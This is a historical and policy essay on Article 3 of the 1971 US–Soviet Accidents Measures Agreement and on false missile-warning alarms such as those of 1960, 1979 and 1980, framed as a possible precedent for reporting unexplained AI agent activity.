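# The 1971 duty to report unidentified objects and interference with missile warning systems, as a precedent for unexplained AI activity

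## Missile warning, false alarms and the 1971 agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, or Accidents Measures Agreement, in Washington on 30 September 1971. It aims to keep a malfunction, a mistake or an unauthorised act from growing into a nuclear war through misunderstanding. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) gives the text of its nine articles with a commentary. Article 1 commits each side to maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Article 2 requires the two sides to notify each other at once of an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and the side whose weapon it is must try to make it harmless. Article 3 also requires immediate notice if missile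 warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, when this could create a risk of nuclear war. Article 4 requires advance notice of planned missile launches that will leave national territory in the other side's direction. Article 5 requires each side to act in other unexplained nuclear incidents so as to reduce the chance that the other misreads it, and allows each to offer or request information. Article 6 makes the Washington–Moscow hotline the main route for urgent messages. The remaining articles provide for consultations and possible amendments, unlimited duration, and entry into force on signature. The agreement grew out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), whose delegations set up one working group on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and another on improving the hotline.

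Articles 1 and 4 concern what a state does with its own weapons, while Article 3 concerns what its sensors detect, including things its operators cannot explain. The two rivals had reason to share even this information because of how missile warning works and how little time it leaves to respond.

### The parts of a missile warning system

The American system is the better documented of the two. After a run of false alerts in 1979 and 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated it for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), divides the system into sensors, the computer centres and communication links that process and carry the sensors' data, and the command posts where officers decide what the data mean.

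Infrared satellites are the first to detect a missile, picking up the heat of its burning rocket motor shortly after launch. The system compares that heat signature with those of earlier Soviet missiles. Ground radars on the American coasts should then detect missiles from submarines within minutes of launch, and those of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System should detect intercontinental missiles several minutes later. The results go to command posts, the most important of which is the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado.

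Satellites detect heat and radars detect solid objects in flight, so an event that causes a false reading in one often doesn't affect the other. The US military calls checking one against the other "dual phenomenology". Newer satellites have replaced those of the 1970s, but American warning assessments still draw on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

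The cross-check covers the sensors but not everything downstream of them, as an incident on 3 June 1980 showed. A faulty circuit in a communications device at NORAD began putting the digit 2 into message fields that should have held zeros, and displays at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, showed missiles on their way to the United States. The duty controller there ordered the alert crews to their aircraft and told them to start the engines. Within minutes, officers at every command post had concluded that the data were wrong, because the satellites and radars showed nothing, the displays disagreed with one another, and the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce. An airborne command post in the Pacific still took off, after NORAD's commander had already confirmed there was no threat.

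### Minutes for a decision

The Congressional Research Service estimates that a long-range missile fired from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that time. If the president wants to respond before the warheads land, detection, assessment, a conference call, the decision and the transmission of orders must all happen within that time. Some analysts estimate that this would leave the president less than 10 minutes.

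At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the US national security adviser, and wrongly reported that a submarine had launched a missile off the coast of Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that the call made Odom "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". A radar had detected a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit, and the system had reported it as a launch and an impact.

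An unexplained signal is dangerous because a government may act on it before finding the explanation. A government that expects an attack to destroy many of its missiles and command posts has a motive to launch on sensor data alone, before confirming the attack, a policy strategists call launch on warning. If the data are wrong, the supposed retaliation starts the war. Lesser steps, such as starting bomber engines, also carry risk. Hart and Goldwater judged that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war in June 1980, and the record of that night supports them. But if Soviet observers had noticed American bombers with their engines running, they would have had an unexplained signal of their own and no way of knowing that a single circuit had caused it.

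The Soviet Union was less ready than the United States to launch its missiles on warning of an attack. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russia's nuclear forces, reconstructs Soviet procedures from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He reports that Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. They chose to absorb an attack and then retaliate, partly because their radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough for launch on warning to work. Under their procedures, an alarm could lead at most to a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Since 2020, Russia has reserved the right in its published doctrine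 to use nuclear weapons on reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking, and a 2024 revision added the massed launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks this may be a way to keep an attacker guessing, and that the basic procedures have probably stayed the same.

American practice left more room for a fast response. The US military stands ready to launch promptly on warning if the president orders it, a policy that the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* describes as consistent since the Cold War. According to a US record by Lambert (1973), however, American officials said in the arms talks that the United States built forces able to survive an attack precisely so that it would not have to depend on launch on warning, which would be "very dangerous". Critics of prompt launch point to the Cold War's false warnings, any of which could have led to war if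 a president had acted on it within half an hour. Defenders reply that a president can always choose to wait, and that few advisers would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out Russian attack.

Even if the defenders are right, someone has to identify an ambiguous signal under time pressure, and asking the other side is often the quickest way to do it.

### The hotline

From 1963, the American and Soviet governments had a direct way to ask each other questions. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had shown them how badly they needed to communicate quickly, and eight months later their representatives in Geneva signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), which set up the hotline, officially called the Direct Communications Link. It consisted of a telegraph cable circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio circuit through Tangier.

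The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* (2020) explains that the first hotline carried only text, between teleprinters, and that the American terminal was in the Pentagon. The red telephone of popular memory never existed, because the two governments decided against voice calls, which would have made their leaders depend on hurried interpreting. Written messages gave them time to read carefully before they answered. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, the United States used the link to explain movements of its fleet in the Mediterranean that Moscow might otherwise have taken as hostile. A second agreement, signed on the same day as the Accidents Measures Agreement, added two satellite circuits, which entered service in January 1978.

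Drennon (1977), an Air Force colonel, wrote in the Pentagon paper *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* that an urgent hotline message of two or three sentences could be sent to Moscow in under five minutes once the president had approved it. Translating an official Soviet message took about ten. One question and one answer would therefore take about 15 minutes, not counting the time Moscow needed to find out the facts. That is half the flight time of an intercontinental missile and the entire flight time of one launched from a nearby submarine. A hotline notice could calm a government that was puzzled and still waiting, but it would probably come too late for one that had already decided to act within minutes.

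### False alarms, missed attacks and the base rate

A false alarm is a warning of attack when there is no attack, and a missed attack is a real one that the system fails to report. Designers cannot eliminate both, because a more sensitive sensor misses fewer launches but also responds to more of the harmless things that resemble one. Hart and Goldwater called the balance between false alarms and missed attacks "a continuing problem". One false alarm came in 1960, when a radar in Greenland reported an attack after picking up echoes from the moon, as the National Security Archive recounts.

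The base rate of missile attack, meaning the share of examined events that are real attacks, is extremely low. From January 1979 to the end of June 1980, American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and 147 more about detections that might have threatened North America. Officers moved four times to the next level, which brings in senior commanders. They never called the final conference, which brings in the president, and no real attack occurred.

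When attacks are very rare, even an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system catches every attack and wrongly flags only one harmless event in a thousand, and one event in a million is an attack. A million events will then produce one true alarm and about a thousand false ones, so any given alarm has roughly a 0.1% chance of being real. If the system wrongly flagged only a tenth as many harmless events, the chance would still be only about 1%.

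Good operators reason this way without doing the arithmetic. On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported several missiles approaching from the United States. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. The satellite's visual picture did not confirm the launches, and Petrov also thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more missiles, and that such a new system was prone to error. Podvig thinks the usual story, in which Petrov alone averted a war, is exaggerated, since the higher command centres would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway. Petrov's reasoning was sound either way, but it depended on how likely he judged an attack to be that autumn. In a more severe crisis, the same signal would have deserved more weight.

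### Observer's notices and originator's notices

A government can send its rival two kinds of notice about an incident. It sends an observer's notice when it has detected something and may not know the cause, and an originator's notice when its own weapon, system or AI model is involved.

Article 4 of the 1971 agreement calls for originator's notices, since a state that plans a missile test knows when and where it will fire. Article 3 calls for observer's notices, which must come from the side whose radar has picked up the unidentified object or whose communications have failed. In 1976 the two governments agreed on standard texts for hotline messages, which Drennon's paper reproduces. The texts on unidentified objects and on interference are requests for urgent clarification from the other side. The text on a failed missile launch, which the launching side sends, is an explanation meant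 to prevent a misreading.

A notice from the country that caused an event is more useful to the recipient than one from a country that only observed it, because it can settle what happened. It is also harder to send, because the sender may have to admit a mistake, and it works only if it reaches the people operating the warning system. In January 1995 Norway gave notice of a scientific rocket launch, but when a Russian warning radar detected the rocket, the system by all indications generated an alarm. Podvig thinks the most likely explanation is that the notice never reached the radar's operators. An observer's notice is easier to send in one respect, since the sender has no mistake to admit. But it reveals what the sender's sensors can and cannot detect, and it may bring no answer if the other side is equally puzzled.

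A government that asks a rival whether it has launched a missile can at least expect the rival to know. It can be less sure of this with an AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on computers with little human direction. The people who run an agent may not know everything it has done, and those who find its traces in a network may be unable to tell whose it is or whether anyone intended what it did. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, so they may soon have to decide what to report through it. Could a duty to report unexplained events work when those events are the activity of an AI system?

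## What Article 3 requires, and how notices were to be sent

Article 3 is one 52-word sentence. Its value as a model for reporting unexplained AI activity depends on what it required the two governments to do and whether they ever did it.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

The text of Article 3, as the U.S. Department of State prints it, has two triggers and one condition that applies to both. The first trigger is "detection by missile warning systems of unidentified objects". It covers only what those systems detect, so a submarine crew that hears something strange has nothing to report under Article 3. Whether an object is "unidentified" depends on what the operators know. A spent rocket body is unidentified to a radar crew that lacks its orbit, even if a tracking centre has that orbit on file.

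Read literally, this wording does not clearly cover the most dangerous kind of false alarm, in which a warning system mistakes something harmless for a missile. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite system reported missiles, not unidentified objects, so in a sense it had identified what it detected, though wrongly. A sensible reading would still cover the case, because Petrov, the duty officer, did not believe the report, but the agreement does not settle the point.

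The second trigger is "signs of interference" with the warning systems or with "related communications facilities". Signs are enough, so a government does not have to prove interference, identify a culprit or even be sure there was one. The cause need not be deliberate, and a storm or a broken part counts if its effects look like interference. Communications facilities matter because sensors are useless if the links that carry their data fail. The false alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a faulty circuit in a communications device, so it would most naturally come under this part of the clause. It is unclear how much "related" covers. It could include only the line between a radar and its computer centre, or also the circuits that carry orders to bomber bases.

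Article 3 requires each side to notify the other "immediately" but sets no limit in minutes. Taken literally, this means giving notice before anyone has finished investigating. Odd readings usually have a harmless cause, so notices sent that early would usually be mistaken, but an officer who checked first would usually end up with nothing to report. Article 2 uses the same word for possible nuclear detonations, but those are far rarer than odd radar returns, and a government is less likely to regret a hasty message about one.

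Under the condition at the end of Article 3, an event counts only if it "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war" between the two countries. "Could" sets a low bar, since the event only has to be capable of creating a risk. A summary on the Federation of American Scientists website is slightly stricter, providing for notice "should a risk of nuclear war arise", and it leaves out interference, but the treaty text is what binds the parties. The duty also covers only the risk of war "between the two countries", so a Soviet alarm about a Chinese missile would not have required a message to Washington unless it threatened to draw the Americans in.

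Without such a condition, the duty would have been unworkable. According to American figures that Hart and Goldwater collected for January 1979 to June 1980, command posts held about seven routine conferences a day. If each had led to a notice, the hotline would have carried little else. Conferences about possible threats took place about twice a week, and only four events in the 18 months went on to senior commanders. A government could defend any of these three levels as the point at which an event "could" create a risk of war, but the lowest would produce almost a thousand times as many notices as the highest.

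### What the agreement leaves open

None of the nine articles defines an unidentified object, interference or a missile warning system. The agreement also does not appoint anyone to decide whether the condition is met, so the government that holds the data decides. That government can judge fairly well whether its own commanders might act on the signal, but the danger also depends on how the rival will interpret any precautions those commanders take, which the government can only guess.

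Article 3 also does not list what a notice must contain. A government could comply with one line saying that it had detected something. It would have a motive to stop there, because giving a position, a time and a trajectory would reveal to the rival how well the government's radars work. Reporting interference is even more awkward, because if the rival is responsible, the notice confirms that its method works.

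The recipient has no duty to reply, and neither side can check whether the other complies. Under the arms limits that the two governments agreed in 1972, each side could use satellites to count the other's missile silos, but satellites cannot show whether a government has withheld a notice. A government that fails to report something odd will normally go undetected, since nobody else has its sensor data.

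Article 3 relies on notice from the side that detects an object, which may belong to the other side, to a third state or to nobody, as when the Greenland radar picked up the moon in 1960. The recipient can explain the object if it is its own, but may know as little as the sender if it belongs to a third state. The notice can help even without an explanation, because a government that asks about an object has probably not concluded that it is under attack. Its rival is better off knowing this before seeing that government's bombers start their engines.

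Article 2 can also require the owner of a nuclear weapon to make it harmless, because such a weapon has an owner. Article 3 places no such duty on the owner of an unidentified object or the source of interference. Whoever runs a jammer, for example, does not have to switch it off or even admit to running it. Such a duty would have been hard to write, since in a typical Article 3 event nobody has yet established who owns the object or caused the interference.

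### How Articles 5, 6 and 7 complete the clause

Article 5 partly fills this gap by giving governments a recognised way to request information in "other situations involving unexplained nuclear incidents", but it does not oblige anyone to answer. It is also arguable whether a strange radar return counts as a "nuclear incident". The sounder reading is that it can, since Article 3 applies only where nuclear war is a possible result.

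Article 6 requires the parties to send urgent messages primarily by the hotline and lets them send less urgent ones by any channel they choose, including diplomats. Because the hotline connects heads of government, a report of an odd signal has to pass from a radar crew up to the head of one government, then from the head of the other down to its warning officers. Each step takes time, which is usually short when a notice under Article 3 is needed, and the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995 showed that a notice can fail to reach the warning officers.

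Under Article 7 the parties consult on how to carry out the agreement and on possible amendments, but only "as mutually agreed", so either side can decline. The article gave the two governments a basis for clarifying, after 1971, some of what they had left vague.

### Why the negotiators kept the duty narrow

Declassified American records explain the agreement's overall shape better than its wording. They show that Moscow began with a much broader proposal. In April 1970 Vladimir Semenov, who led the Soviet delegation to the arms talks, called for joint and separate measures against accidental launches, and for steps to prevent a war that a third country might provoke. His only concrete example was a geographical limit on missile submarine patrols, according to the American delegation's reports, which are cited in a note to Smith's *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation*.

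In May 1970 Washington had its delegation revise a draft statement to avoid any suggestion of joint systems for dealing with accidental or unauthorised launches, according to the record by Lambert. The proposal about third countries troubled Washington more. At a concert in Vienna, Semenov had handed over a note that, to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, seemed almost to propose an alliance against countries that committed provocative acts. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger recorded a meeting that July with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Kissinger expected no great difficulty over the technical means of notification, but he saw the political cooperation as a significant change in international relations. Dobrynin answered that an agreement on provocative attack was the main political fact for Moscow, but that Moscow would drop any clause that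 gave offence.

The final text creates no joint system and contains no promise to act together against anyone. Each side watches with its own sensors, makes its own judgement and sends a message. The text addresses third countries only through the word "unidentified", which covers a missile from China or France without naming either. That reading is an inference from the negotiations, since none of these records explains the choice of the word. If it is right, the clause would have suited both governments because they could exchange information about a third state's missile without committing themselves to do anything about it.

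Because the agreement was narrow, the negotiators could also finish it early. In August 1971 Nixon authorised the delegation to conclude it without waiting for the rest of the arms talks, once Washington had approved the text and consulted Congress and its allies. According to the instruction, in the National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971), a subgroup of the talks wrote the text.

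### The Commission, the standard texts and the Risk Reduction Centers

In December 1972 the two governments set up the Standing Consultative Commission, a permanent joint body that dealt with questions about how they were carrying out their arms agreements. They also made it responsible for the 1971 agreement, including the consultations under Article 7. Robert Buchheim, its American commissioner, described its work in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). On American initiative, the Commission had negotiated a protocol in 1975 and 1976 to speed up the "immediate" notices that the agreement requires. The protocol entered into force on 30 March 1977.

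The standard hotline texts of 1976, which Drennon reproduces, served the same purpose. Agreeing on a text in advance saves drafting and should save much of the ten minutes it took to translate an official message. It also partly settles what a notice should contain. But the texts for unidentified objects and for interference do not quite match Article 3, which obliges a government to tell its rival something, because they are written as questions to the rival. This makes practical sense, since an observer who cannot explain an event has little to tell, but the message then succeeds only if the rival replies, which no article requires.

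The 1972 treaty on missile defences also gave the Commission the task of considering unintended interference with "national technical means of verification", the satellites and other sensors each side used to check the other's compliance. Commissioners could take up this interference at their next session, whereas Article 3 deals with interference too urgent to wait for one.

In 1987 the two governments agreed to establish Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that exchange notices under various arms control agreements. The Centers have communications similar to the modernised hotline but separate from it. They took over the advance notices of missile launches that Article 4 requires. Their founders did not intend them to manage crises and kept the hotline for heads of government. Article 3 requires notices when war is a possibility, so the hotline remained the natural route for them. As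 a result, officials get regular practice in handling routine launch notices, while any procedure for Article 3 has to work on one of its first uses.

Article 3 stayed in force alongside the Centers, and a later US–Soviet agreement reaffirmed the 1971 obligations. However, under rules agreed in 1989, a party "may inform" the other of interference with its command networks, but did not have to (Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*).

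### The false alarm of November 1979

The best test of the agreement in the public record came on 9 November 1979, when a software simulation of a Soviet missile attack appeared on NORAD's live warning displays. The false data also appeared at the Strategic Air Command and in the Pentagon's command centre. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) collects the documents on what followed and includes the story that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was about to telephone Carter when he heard that other warning systems had detected no launches.

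The United States did not tell the Soviet Union about the false alarm. The story appeared in the American press two days later, and on 13 November Dobrynin brought the State Department a message from the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance (1979) attached the full text to that evening's report to Carter. Brezhnev wrote that "reports have been received" of a false signal of nuclear attack, called the event "fraught with a tremendous danger" and asked what kind of mechanism could allow it. He was especially troubled by reports that neither the president nor the secretary of defense had learned of the alarm at the time.

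Brezhnev's message does not mention the 1971 agreement, although he could have cited several of its articles. Article 5 permits requests for information such as his question about the mechanism. He could also have argued that the United States had failed to give notice under Article 3. He made neither point in legal terms, and he sent the message through an ambassador four days after the event, when the matter was no longer urgent.

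American officials treated the message mainly as a political move. NATO was due to decide in December whether to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe, and the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) warned allies that Moscow might use the alarm to cast doubt on American control of nuclear weapons. It also gave them a fairly full account of what had happened. Part of a recorded test had gone out by mistake, all commands had recognised the data as false in less than six minutes, and a few air defence aircraft without nuclear weapons had taken off. The telegram does not mention the agreement either.

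The allies received these facts on 28 November. The Soviet government got no reply until 4 December, 25 days after the alarm. The Pentagon had supplied the first draft. In the final version, the United States called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that its forces were under reliable control. Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the wording was gratuitously insulting and the Soviet worry reasonable, because false alerts were "not a rare occurrence". According to the National Security Archive, Vance had approved this version by accident. A mid-level official delivered it to a Soviet embassy counsellor. The Soviets answered that they had written out of "profound and natural concern" and did not want to argue. The Archive's descriptions of the reply and the Soviet answer don't mention any appeal to the agreement, but they are short and may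 have left one out.

It was unclear whether the United States had broken Article 3. Its sensors had detected no unidentified object, because the attack existed only on the displays. Test data that leak into a live warning system could count as interference in a broad sense, since the text does not require that an outsider cause it. But the article's final condition gave Washington a good defence. Its officers had dismissed the warning within six minutes, roughly the time it takes to send a short hotline message, so it could say that the warning had never come near to causing a war. Brezhnev held that the world could have been "on the brink of a precipice" without American leaders knowing. The agreement gave neither side a way to establish who was right.

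A notice would have done some good even after the alarm was over. It would have given Soviet leaders an official account to compare with newspaper reports, at least one of which relied on misleading information about how far up the chain of command the warning had gone. It would also have explained the aircraft, if Soviet intelligence had noticed any. This would have been an originator's notice, in which the United States admitted a fault in its own equipment, and Article 3 was not really designed to produce that kind of message.

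Dobrynin also raised the alarms of June 1980 with Vance's successor, Edmund Muskie, who answered that human judgement was a safeguard against a false signal starting a war. Reporters had asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and set off a chain reaction. An unnamed official could only hope that the Soviet system had the same safeguards as the American one.

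### Whether anyone has sent an Article 3 notice

No Article 3 notice is publicly known. The hotline's best-known uses, recorded in the Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement* (1963), concerned the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, not odd signals on a warning system.

Either government may still have used the clause. Leaders' messages on the hotline are secret unless a government releases them, and much of the Soviet record remains closed. Neither side could publish the Standing Consultative Commission's proceedings without the consent of both commissioners. Buchheim called the commission a "silent service" and thought privacy had helped it solve problems, though the American side did tell congressional committees about specific understandings. If either government complained there about the alarm of November 1979, the complaint could easily have stayed secret. A notice that worked well would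 also have left little trace, because nothing would have happened next.

The evidence is much stronger for November 1979. Brezhnev's message reads as though he had learned of the alarm from reports, and the American officials who drafted the reply would surely have mentioned a notice if they had sent one. So in the best-documented case, the United States did not notify the Soviet Union of its false alarm. For other incidents, we cannot tell from the public record whether governments ignored the clause, used it in secret, or never thought an event had met its condition.

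Post Apocalyptic Media reports that David Grusch, a former US intelligence officer, claimed in 2023 that Article 3 was written with UFOs in mind and that the two sides had used it for them. The clause is not evidence of anything more exotic than the wording and records suggest. It covers any object that warning crews cannot identify, and the negotiating records cited here concern accidental launches and attacks by third countries.

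The most likely reason no notices are known is that, once the danger seemed over, sending one to Moscow would have seemed more embarrassing than obligatory. In the alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers decided within minutes that the warnings were false, though tracing the causes took much longer.

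## Unidentified objects: how a warning system sorts what it detects

Officers only had to rule out an attack to dismiss an alarm, and the American warning system had a well-practised routine for that. An object could therefore remain "unidentified", as Article 3 puts it, long after it had stopped causing concern.

### From signal to assessment

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh 1985), by a US Navy lieutenant, describes how the system handles a detection. A satellite detects a source of heat and relays the signal to its ground station, where a computer analyses it, passes the result to an operator and generates a message to the command posts. Within about 30 seconds of a launch, a "quick look" report flags something that might be a missile. Over the next minute and a half, a fuller report gives the probable launch point and direction. The command post checks that the station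 sent the message, and the sensors keep tracking the object and sending updates.

NORAD then tried to explain the detection. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, NORAD's command director called sensor sites around the world, and specialist centres inside the headquarters checked for different causes. The Missile Warning Center asked the site whether the indication was valid, which could expose a fault anywhere between the sensor and NORAD's screens. The Space Center compared the object with a catalogue of more than 4,000 objects already in space. The Solar Center reported any solar activity, and the Intelligence Center supplied other relevant information, such as news of a scheduled missile test. NORAD's commander used the answers to judge whether the detection was a threat to North America.

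The catalogue worked least well for objects about to fall out of orbit. Drag from the thin upper atmosphere makes their paths hard to predict, just when they begin to come down as a warhead would. The spent rocket body that led to Colonel Odom's phone call in October 1979 was one of these. His memo from that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), mentions another from a few weeks earlier, when a radar in North Dakota reported a track with "high confidence". The radar had tracked the object accurately, but the system had misidentified it, and it was a decaying space object.

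Crews got a lot of practice with real missiles, which were much more common than falling debris. Odom (1978) told the national security adviser in *Items of Interest from the NMCC Visit* that warning satellites recorded launches almost every day, so their operators knew the satellites' quirks well. The journalist James Canan reported that by 1989 the Missile Warning Center was receiving data on up to 600 launches a year. Marsh explains that crews treated even an expected test as an unknown launch until they had calculated where the missile would land. If it was going to land in the ocean, as test missiles usually did, they classed it as no threat.

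### Three levels of conference

When a detection needed a joint judgement, the command posts conferred by telephone. Hart and Goldwater describe three levels.

A missile display conference linked the duty officers at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon's command centre and its alternate site in Maryland. Any of these officers could call a conference if the data suggested a possible threat. NORAD also routinely called conferences when it moved or adjusted a sensor, since the change might produce odd readings.

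A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They tried to establish what the threat was and could order first steps to protect the forces, such as preparing bombers for take-off. Only a missile attack conference would bring in the president and all the other senior officials.

NORAD's commander was mainly responsible for deciding whether to go up a level. In Marsh's account, the call to the sensor site mattered most. If the site's own displays were blank, NORAD looked for a fault in its own equipment. If they matched NORAD's, the commander called a threat assessment conference and then had to state high or low confidence in the warning. High confidence required confirmation from a second kind of sensor and led to a missile attack conference.

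Officers did not always follow this scheme, so the level an event reached is only a rough guide to how seriously anyone took it. In October 1979 they opened a threat assessment conference based on data from one of three radars on the West Coast. Odom's memo also mentions a higher level, the NUCFLASH conference, which would have added the national security adviser, the secretary of defense and General Jones. Strictly, the Pentagon duty officer should have called it, but no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing, so the officer held back. On 3 June 1980 a duty officer called a threat assessment conference to close the incident, so that every command post would know there was no threat.

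### How many events went up

Hart and Goldwater's counts stop in June 1980. Marsh later published NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983, which match Hart and Goldwater's for 1979. The last column gives the share of possible threats that led to a threat assessment conference, calculated from NORAD's figures.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Missile display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences | Share that went up |
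|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 | 0% |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 | 2.9% |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 | 2.6% |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 | 1.3% |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 | 0% |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 | 0% |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 | 0.6% |

Over the seven years, about one in 167 possible threats went up a level. If routine conferences are included, the figure is about one in 3,100, but most routine conferences concerned events that nobody had taken for an attack. No event led to a missile attack conference.

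The number of possible threats rose almost sixfold without a matching rise in danger. Marsh attributes the increase to NORAD's more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests, and the Joint Chiefs' revised criteria for calling a conference. The zeros after 1980 are also partly due to changes in procedure. The Joint Chiefs redefined the conferences after the June alarms, according to a NORAD talking paper, Budura (1980), *3/6 June False Indications*. Marsh adds that by then NORAD would probably stop the process if the sensor site did not confirm a warning, so some of the alarms that escalated in earlier years would no longer have done so.

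The counts are not quite complete either. In *Daily Report Item*, a memo of 21 June 1978, Odom (1978) called that day's threat assessment conference the third of the year, but NORAD lists only two for all of 1978. Until June 1980, nobody recorded how often a computer or communications device sent out false data by itself, though NORAD spokesmen guessed two or three times a year. These gaps don't change the broad result that the officers on duty settled more than 99% of possible threats among themselves.

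### The moon over Greenland

A warning system can misidentify an object it was not built to recognise, as the false alarm of 5 October 1960 shows. That day the early warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, detected the moon rising over Norway. It reported dozens of approaching Soviet missiles, and NORAD went to its highest level of alert, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. The system gave the attack a certainty of 99.9%, Borning (1987) writes in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*.

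A radar measures distance by timing echoes. An object 5,000 kilometres away returns an echo in about a thirtieth of a second, but an echo from the moon takes more than two and a half seconds. By then the radar has sent out many more pulses. If a computer matches the echo to one of those later pulses, it will calculate that the moon is thousands of kilometres away instead of hundreds of thousands. This is the most likely reason the moon appeared to be something within missile range. A computer could also have mistaken repeated echoes from such a large body for many separate objects.

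Borning attributes the failure to nobody having thought about the moon when specifying how the system should behave. This also helps explain the 99.9% figure, which presumably measured how well the echoes fitted the computer's description of an attack. The computer had no description of anything its designers had left out, so the figure could not have measured the chance that the echoes came from such a source.

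Most of the checks that NORAD used in later years would not have helped much in 1960. A call to Thule would have confirmed that the radar was receiving echoes. A second radar of the same design might have picked up the moon too. The space catalogue would have helped only if it had included the moon. An infrared satellite would have exposed the mistake by detecting no burning rocket motors, but the United States was still preparing to deploy its missile warning satellites at the end of the decade. The officers had to rely on their judgement. They quickly understood that the report was false, according to the National Security Archive, so the high alert was probably short.

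Moscow could not have cleared the matter up either. There was no hotline yet, and the Soviet government would have said it had launched nothing whether or not that was true.

This mistake was easy to prevent afterward, because astronomers can predict the moon's position far in advance and a computer can disregard echoes from that direction. Much of the knowledge built into a warning system accumulates this way. Something unforeseen causes a false alarm, someone identifies the cause, and it is expected the next time.

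### Why two kinds of sensor must agree

Requiring a second kind of sensor protects against false alarms from causes that nobody has foreseen, because operators can see that the second signal is missing without knowing what caused the first. Sunlight reflected towards a satellite can look like a rocket motor, but it gives a radar nothing to track. The moon and falling debris return radar echoes, but no satellite will have detected a launch that could explain them. Something harmless would pass both tests only if it produced the right kind of heat and then a solid object on a matching path.

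In Marsh's analysis, both sensors must roughly agree on where the missile came from and where it will land. If their faults are independent, they should agree this way by coincidence less than once in 19,000 years. Looser agreement can mislead. Borning recounts that on 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, the American command in Europe received four reports in one night: unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The reports seemed to fit together, but they concerned four different events, so none confirmed another. One American general reportedly feared that they might set off NATO's war plan, which at the time meant a massive nuclear attack. The jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had suffered a mechanical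 failure, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

Marsh estimates that the second sensor would confirm a launch 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after liftoff. With an intercontinental missile, that would still leave the president more than ten minutes to decide. But a missile from a submarine might fly for only 12 minutes. Confirmation at 9.5 minutes would then leave two and a half minutes before impact, and Marsh allows at least three minutes to carry out a launch order. The rule therefore gives the least protection when commanders have the strongest motive to act on a single sensor.

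It also cannot distinguish an attack from a test, because a test missile is hot and solid too. In March 1980 a Soviet exercise near the Kuril Islands led to a threat assessment conference. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told the national security adviser that one missile's "fan", the area where it might land, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had correctly detected missiles, but the conference ended five minutes later, when officers worked out that the missiles were landing in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory.

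### Shared computers and links

Two sensors are no longer independent once their data passes through the same equipment. Satellites and the newer coastal radars sent their data straight to all four command posts. The other sensors reported only to NORAD, which processed their data and passed on the results. A fault in NORAD's computers or outgoing links could therefore put false missiles on screens elsewhere even when every sensor was working normally.

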